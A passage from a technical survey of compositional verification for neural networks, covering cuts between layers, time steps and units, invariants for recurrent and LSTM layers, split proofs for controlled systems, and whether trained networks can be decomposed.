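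Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the computing resources needed for the coefficients themselves. Their system, Scepter, works out once for each architecture which coefficients can be nonzero, then reuses the result for new weights and inputs. It can do this because the result often depends only on how the network's layers connect. Scepter also frees large tables from memory earlier. It used 2.6 times less GPU memory than Neuton, the system it builds on, and gives the same bounds in exact arithmetic.

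Scepter ran DeepPoly, a widely used bound-propagation method, on whole networks with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons. In the same tests, the largest network any other DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000. Because Scepter doesn't cut the network, it keeps relations that a box would lose. However, a completed run only means that DeepPoly produced bounds, which may be too loose to prove a property. CoVeNN can run a verifier with case splitting on each part, which takes more memory but can prove more. The two approaches could be combined, since a verifier that needs less memory would allow larger parts and fewer cuts.

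### What CoVeNN cannot settle

CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown", never a counterexample. As in a snapshot network, a violation in the last part may start from values that the real network never produces, such as a = 1 and b = −1 in the earlier example. To confirm a violation, a tool would have to search again through the earlier parts for an input that produces the value at the cut.

In the study, 42 of the 140 properties remained unsettled by every tool, and no tool found a counterexample to any property. Some of the 42 may be false, and others may be true but need more time or an interface condition that a box cannot express. Duong and colleagues plan to use violations in later parts to choose which limits to tighten. This would direct the effort better, but tighter limits still could not express a relation such as a = b.

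In a residual network, the position of a cut matters. Each block sends its input along both a main path and a shortcut, then adds the two results. A cut through the middle of a block would need limits for both paths and would lose the connection between them, as in the example where N₁ outputs x twice. A cut between blocks crosses only one set of values. CoVeNN favours small cuts, and therefore cuts between blocks, but a network with many long shortcuts may have no position where such a cut is possible.

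CoVeNN also requires a network without loops, so that the parts form a chain. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes the same restriction for the simplest assume-guarantee rule, which does not support circular reasoning. Suppose two components feed each other, and each copies its input to its output. Both satisfy the contract "if my input is at most 1, my output is at most 1", yet the value 5 could circulate between them forever. Rules for circular systems exist, but Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that they are sound only with an inductive argument, for example over time. A recurrent layer is such a loop, because it receives its own earlier output.

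## Composition for networks with memory

Jacoby and colleagues end their 2020 paper with a plan to break a recurrent network into several smaller networks whose invariants are easier to infer. They give the idea one sentence and don't say where to cut or how to join the results. The plan can work only if four things are true:

1. The network has a useful place to cut, where the parts on either side depend on each other only weakly.
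2. Each part has an invariant that is easier to find than one for the whole network.
3. Each part guarantees what the other parts assume about it.
4. The guarantees together are strong enough to prove the property.

One can split a feed-forward network between layers. In a recurrent network, one can also split between time steps or between the units of a single layer.

### Cutting between time steps

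An unrolled network is a chain of copies, and only the stored values pass from one copy to the next. If the interface condition is the same at every cut, it is an inductive invariant, because the proof for each copy assumes it for the incoming values and establishes it for the outgoing ones. If the conditions differ, each copy needs its own proof. CoVeNN could in principle verify an unrolled network in parts, since the network is feed-forward, but the number of parts would grow with the number of time steps.

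The cuts can be more than one step apart. In the earlier two-unit layer that turns its values by 45 degrees and shrinks them by 10%, no box is an invariant for a single step. Two steps turn the values by 90 degrees and shrink them to 81% of their size, so a square box maps into itself. Suppose each unit also receives an input between −1 and 1 at every step, and both values start between −12 and 12. After two steps, they are at most 0.81 × 12 + 2.27 = 11.99 in magnitude, so the box is an invariant for every second step. At the steps in between, they are at most 1.27 × 12 + 1, or about 16.3, in magnitude.

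This proof needs two copies of the layer for any horizon. Other angles may need more, but four copies are always enough at 10% shrinkage, because over four steps the values shrink by more than a factor of 1.41, the most a rotation can enlarge a box. At 1% shrinkage, the same argument needs 35 copies. Longer parts preserve relations between units for more steps, but they also contain more ReLUs for the verifier to split.

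### Cutting between layers

Within a time step, values in a stack of recurrent layers flow only upwards, and each layer's memory stays inside that layer. A lower layer's guarantee therefore never depends on the layers above it, so a verifier can work from the bottom up, as the layer-by-layer search of Jacoby and colleagues does. The easiest place to split the network is after the last recurrent layer, because everything above it is feed-forward and needs no invariant.

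The main loss is in relations between layers. In the following example, a and e belong to the lower layer, s belongs to the upper one, and there is no activation function:

a(t) = x(t)

e(t) = x(t) − a(t−1)

s(t) = s(t−1) + e(t)

Let the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The unit e computes how much the input has changed, and s adds up the changes, so s always equals the current input and stays between −1 and 1. But the tightest limits on e at a single step are −2 and 2. If the analysis of the upper layer uses only those limits, it can't rule out s rising by 2 at every step and reaching 40 after 20 steps.

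The invariant s = a would prove the true limit, but it mentions both layers, so it cannot be expressed within either part alone. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Dardik and Kang, gives a way to handle this problem for distributed protocols. The components of such a protocol share no variables, so they have no common terms for an interface condition. Dardik and Kang add auxiliary variables, which record what has passed between the components without affecting the system. In a database protocol, for instance, one variable records whether a server has ever sent a "prepared" message.

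For the two layers, a suitable auxiliary variable is the running total A of the values of e. The lower layer's proof can show that A = a, so A stays between −1 and 1. The upper layer's proof can show that s = A, because both start at zero and add the same number at each step. Together, the two proofs show that s stays between −1 and 1, and neither mentions the other layer's memory. The difficulty is finding the right auxiliary variable, which is obvious here but would not be in a trained network.

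Dardik and Kang chose all their cuts and interface conditions by hand, and they describe automating the conditions as a significant research problem. Their speedup on a standard commit protocol was also small. Searching for one invariant of the whole protocol took 35 seconds, and searching its three components took 15, 30 and 6 seconds. Dividing the protocol therefore saves about 4 seconds if the component searches run in parallel and adds about 17 seconds if they run one after another. A larger protocol used at the database company MongoDB provides stronger evidence for dividing protocols. Dardik and Kang believe no existing automatic method can handle it, and they found an invariant for it semi-automatically by dividing it.

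*Modular Verification of Neural Networks*, a poster by Kern and Teuber offering a student research project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes interface conditions that are more general than boxes. One condition would relate a network's inputs to the values at the cut, and another would relate those values to the outputs. Such conditions could express a relation like a = b. The poster names LSTMs as a particular target but gives no method for handling their memory.

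### Cutting between units of one layer

The units of a layer feed each other, so splitting the layer in two makes the proof about each part depend on what is proved about the other. This circular reasoning is unsound when there is no memory between the parts, as in the earlier example of the value 5 circulating between two components.

The same circular argument is sound when every connection between the parts passes through a memory unit. Under its contract, each part is then within its limits at step t if both parts were within theirs at step t − 1. Both start within their limits because the stored values are zero, so by induction they stay within them at every step. The value 5 cannot circulate, because it is not there at the start and its first appearance would break a contract. The plain update rule always meets the memory requirement, since no unit reads another unit in its own layer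 within the same step.

Sound contracts still have to exist, and that depends on how strongly the parts influence each other. Suppose each of two parts keeps 0.8 of its own value and receives a share c of the other's:

p(t) = 0.8 · p(t−1) + c · q(t−1) + x(t)

q(t) = 0.8 · q(t−1) + c · p(t−1) + y(t)

Let the inputs x and y lie between −d and d, and let both contracts limit the stored values to the range from −B to B. The next value can be as large as 0.8B + cB + d, which must not exceed B. This gives

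B ≥ d/(0.2 − c)

Without coupling (c = 0), the smallest limit is 5d. It doubles to 10d at c = 0.1 and reaches 100d at c = 0.19. When c is 0.2 or more, no limit works, because each part passes on at least as much as it loses.

Here the contracts fail only when the network's values can grow without limit. At c = 0.2, a constant input of d to both parts raises both values by d at every step. If the second part receives −c · p(t−1) instead, the feedback between the parts becomes negative, and the values stay bounded for every c below 0.6. The contracts still fail at c = 0.2, because they bound only the size of each value and ignore its sign.

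| Share c | Limit from contracts | Real limit, same signs | Real limit, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5d | 5d | 5d |
| 0.1 | 10d | 10d | 6.3d |
| 0.2 | None | None | 7.1d |
| 0.3 | None | None | 8.6d |

If the property requires p to stay below 12d, for example, the contracts can prove it only for c below about 0.117. With opposite signs, the property still holds at c = 0.3. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so the lack of a contract doesn't mean the memory grows without limit.

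The limit also grows with the number of parts. If each part receives a share of 0.02 from every other part, the limit is 5.6d with two parts, 8.3d with five and 50d with ten. With eleven parts, the shares each part receives add up to 0.2 and no limit exists.

A tool also has to find both limits, although each depends on the other. It could calculate them alternately, starting with the limit p would have if q were zero. At c = 0.1, this gives 5d for p, then 7.5d for q, 8.75d for p and so on. These limits approach 10d without reaching it, so the tool would have to round up and check the result. At c = 0.19, each step closes only 5% of the remaining gap. Solving for both limits at once avoids this. The mixed-integer program of Jacoby and colleagues solves for the slopes in a layer together in this way.

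### LSTM contracts that are easy to find

In an LSTM layer, the gates take the cells' previous outputs as input, so the cells affect one another only through memory. Each output is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. This bound gives the cells a valid contract before any search begins.

This contract also limits each stored value. Suppose that, for all allowed inputs and all previous outputs between −1 and 1, the forget gate never exceeds f and the input gate never exceeds i. The new candidate value is usually a tanh, so its size is at most 1. Each step therefore multiplies the stored value by at most f and adds or subtracts at most i. If f is below 1, the stored value stays within i/(1 − f) of zero however many steps the network runs, because f times this limit, plus i, equals the limit.

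However, the invariant may be too weak to be useful. With f = 0.9 and i = 1, the stored value can be as large as 10, and tanh(10) is so close to 1 that the guarantee on the output barely improves. With f = 0.5 and i = 0.2, the stored value stays within ±0.4 and the output within ±0.38, which can in turn tighten the gates' ranges. The method therefore works best on cells that forget quickly, but designers choose LSTMs mainly for tasks that need a long memory.

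### What smaller parts save

The template of Jacoby and colleagues sets separate limits for each unit, so it already divides the layer, in effect, into parts of one unit each. Using the same template with larger parts would produce the same inequalities. Larger parts help only if the invariant inside each part is richer, for example by including limits on sums and differences of units.

The table counts the inequalities for a layer of 16 units under the three templates from the section on larger networks.

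| Parts | Single units | Also sums and differences of two | All combinations with weights −1, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part of 16 units | 32 | 512 | 43 million |
| 2 parts of 8 | 32 | 256 | 13,120 |
| 4 parts of 4 | 32 | 128 | 320 |
| 8 parts of 2 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

With the largest template, splitting the units into four parts reduces the number of inequalities from 43 million to 320, but the invariant can then no longer relate units in different parts.

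A layer of four units shows when this works. The units form two pairs, and each pair rotates its values by 45 degrees and shrinks them by 10%, as before. Each unit also receives an input between −1 and 1, plus c times the value of the matching unit in the other pair. No box is an invariant, even without coupling, but with an octagon for each pair, contracts exist for every c below 0.1. At c = 0.05, they bound each unit's value by about 24 in magnitude, and the sums and differences within each pair by about 34. The memory fades for c up to about 0.135, so splitting the layer into pairs loses the cases between 0.1 and 0.135.

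In the earlier layer of 16 evenly connected units, a limit on the length of the whole list of stored values is an invariant, but verification in parts can fail even when the layer is cut into only two halves. If the signs of the weights follow the pattern of a Hadamard matrix, each half's new values are 0.64 times a rotated or reflected mix of both halves' old values. If both halves have length R, either can grow to 1.27R in one step. Contracts that limit only the length of each half therefore cannot hold, no matter what other relations the invariant inside a half includes.

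Cutting a network between units is therefore worthwhile when the units form weakly connected groups, the relations needed to prove the property lie within those groups, and the looser limits still leave enough margin for the proof.

### Splitting the proof for a controlled system

Zhou and Tripakis implemented a related split in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2024). Their network is feed-forward, but it controls an environment whose state carries over from one step to the next, so proving safety over unlimited time again requires an inductive invariant. Checking the invariant involves both the network, which general-purpose solvers have trouble with, and the environment, which specialised network verifiers have trouble with.

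Zhou and Tripakis split the proof that each step preserves the invariant into two parts, one for the network and one for the environment. The first shows that the invariant and the network together imply a bridge condition, and the second shows that the bridge condition and the environment together preserve the invariant. The bridge condition is an interface condition in the sense of the previous section.

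They show with a small counter that a bridge about the network's output alone may be too weak. The state s counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. The network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset, and it outputs 1 only at s = 3. The invariant is that s lies between 0 and 3. A bridge that says only "the output is −1 or 1" allows an output of −1 at s = 3, which would move the counter to 4. The bridge therefore has to relate the output to the state. Their algorithm builds such a bridge piece by piece:

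1. Start with the whole invariant as a single region of states.
2. Use the bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA to compute a range for the network's outputs over the region.
3. Ask Z3, a general solver for logical formulas, whether every state in the region, combined with every output in the range, leads back into the invariant. If so, add the region and its output range to the bridge.
4. If not, ask Z3 whether every such combination leads out of the invariant. If so, the invariant is not inductive, and the search stops.
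5. Otherwise, divide the region at the midpoint of every dimension and repeat from step 2 for each piece.

The proof is complete when no regions are left. The algorithm might keep dividing forever, although it finished in every experiment.

In the test system, an object with coordinates x and y must stay inside a rectangle on its way to a target. The network outputs a horizontal and a vertical movement, and the system adds one-tenth of each to the position. A noisy version multiplies the movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the same candidate invariant for every network, that x is between 0.25 and 0.95 and y is between 0.55 and 0.95. The table shows the time in seconds to check this candidate, with a limit of one hour.

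| Network | Whole proof | Split proof | Whole proof, noisy | Split proof, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 39.73 | 0.83 |
| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | Timeout | 0.46 |
| 2 × 128 | Timeout | 2.21 | Timeout | 1.43 |
| 2 × 1,024 | Timeout | 1.94 | Timeout | 5.23 |

The split proof was about 2,900 times faster on the 2 × 56 network without noise. It confirmed the candidate invariant in every case except the 2 × 128 network without noise, where it showed that the candidate is not inductive. That result doesn't mean the system is unsafe, since another invariant might work.

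Part of the speedup comes from the change of tool, because the unsplit proof ran only on Z3. Zhou and Tripakis also tried specialised verifiers on it, but these could not express operations such as adding the network's input to its output. However, the verifier NNV handled 50 steps of the noise-free system with the largest network in a few seconds. NNV and a similar tool failed on some other instances because their over-approximations were too loose. The split proof's main advantage over NNV is therefore that it covers unlimited time.

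The same algorithm could in principle check an invariant for a recurrent network, with the stored values as part of the state. The number of regions would be the main obstacle. The algorithm divides a region with two coordinates into four pieces, and its proofs for the 2 × 1,024 networks ended with 115 regions without noise and 307 with it. It would divide a region with 16 memory units into 65,536 pieces at the first division. The method also starts from a given invariant. Searching for candidates is the harder part for recurrent networks, and Zhou and Tripakis leave it to future work.

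### Whether trained networks have separable parts

Training doesn't aim for weakly connected groups, so a trained network may not have any. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tested whether classifiers can be divided into one smaller component per class. They count a division as successful if it meets three conditions:

- The components together choose a different label from the original network on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the label.
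- No two components share more than half of the units that either of them uses.
- Every component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The exact boundary is too hard to compute, so Lee and colleagues use the 20% of samples on which the top two scores are closest. To build a component, they keep the network's weights fixed and learn which half of the units to delete. The training examples include inputs close to the boundary, which they find by attacking the network and then searching between the original and the altered input.

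Lee and colleagues tested four combinations of model and task, and only one met all the conditions. BERT-small, a language model, met them on a task with 14 text categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 36%. It failed on a news task with four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also changed too many labels near the boundary. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely allow such divisions and vision models do not. The evidence for the claim about language models is weak, because they tested only one and it passed only one of its two tasks.

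Wanda, an ordinary pruning method that deletes individual weights, kept the disagreement below 1% on the 14-category task. But its components shared 99% of their units, so it had kept nearly the same network for every class. Lower disagreement also came with more overlap in the image classifiers. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models spread the information about each class over many shared features.

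These results bear only indirectly on verification. The study included no recurrent networks, and its components approximate the original network, whereas the cuts described above leave the network unchanged. A robustness proof for the components would not carry over to the original, because their outputs differ on some inputs near the boundary, where robustness is most in doubt. Lee and colleagues claim in their introduction that division makes verification more scalable, but they leave evaluating that benefit to future work.

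For a recurrent layer, a simpler measurement would be to group the units in different ways and compare the weights in H within groups to those between groups. In a layer of 16 units split into four equal groups, 192 of the 256 weights connect different groups. These would have to be much smaller than the other 64 for splitting the layer this way to work.

### Training a network to be cut

Another option is to plan the parts before training. With recurrent networks, Ivanov and colleagues' race-track method would also need a condition on the stored values at each handover between segments, unless the next network starts with an empty memory.

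Training can also limit the weights directly. Suppose the absolute weights in every row of H add up to at most s, with s below 1, and the inputs and biases contribute at most d to each unit. Every stored value stays within d/(1 − s) of zero. This bound also holds for ReLU units and requires no search. However, the same restriction limits the network's memory, because a change of 1 in the stored values can change later ones by at most sᵏ after k steps. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the share of a change that can survive 50 steps from about 0.5% to about 61%, but it also raises the bound on stored values from 10d to 100d.

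A milder restriction would apply only to the weights between parts. Each part could then keep a long memory, if a richer invariant covers it. But the longer the memory, the weaker the coupling must be. If each part keeps 0.99 of its value instead of 0.8, the limit in the coupling example becomes d/(0.01 − c), so the share that passes between the parts must stay below 1%.
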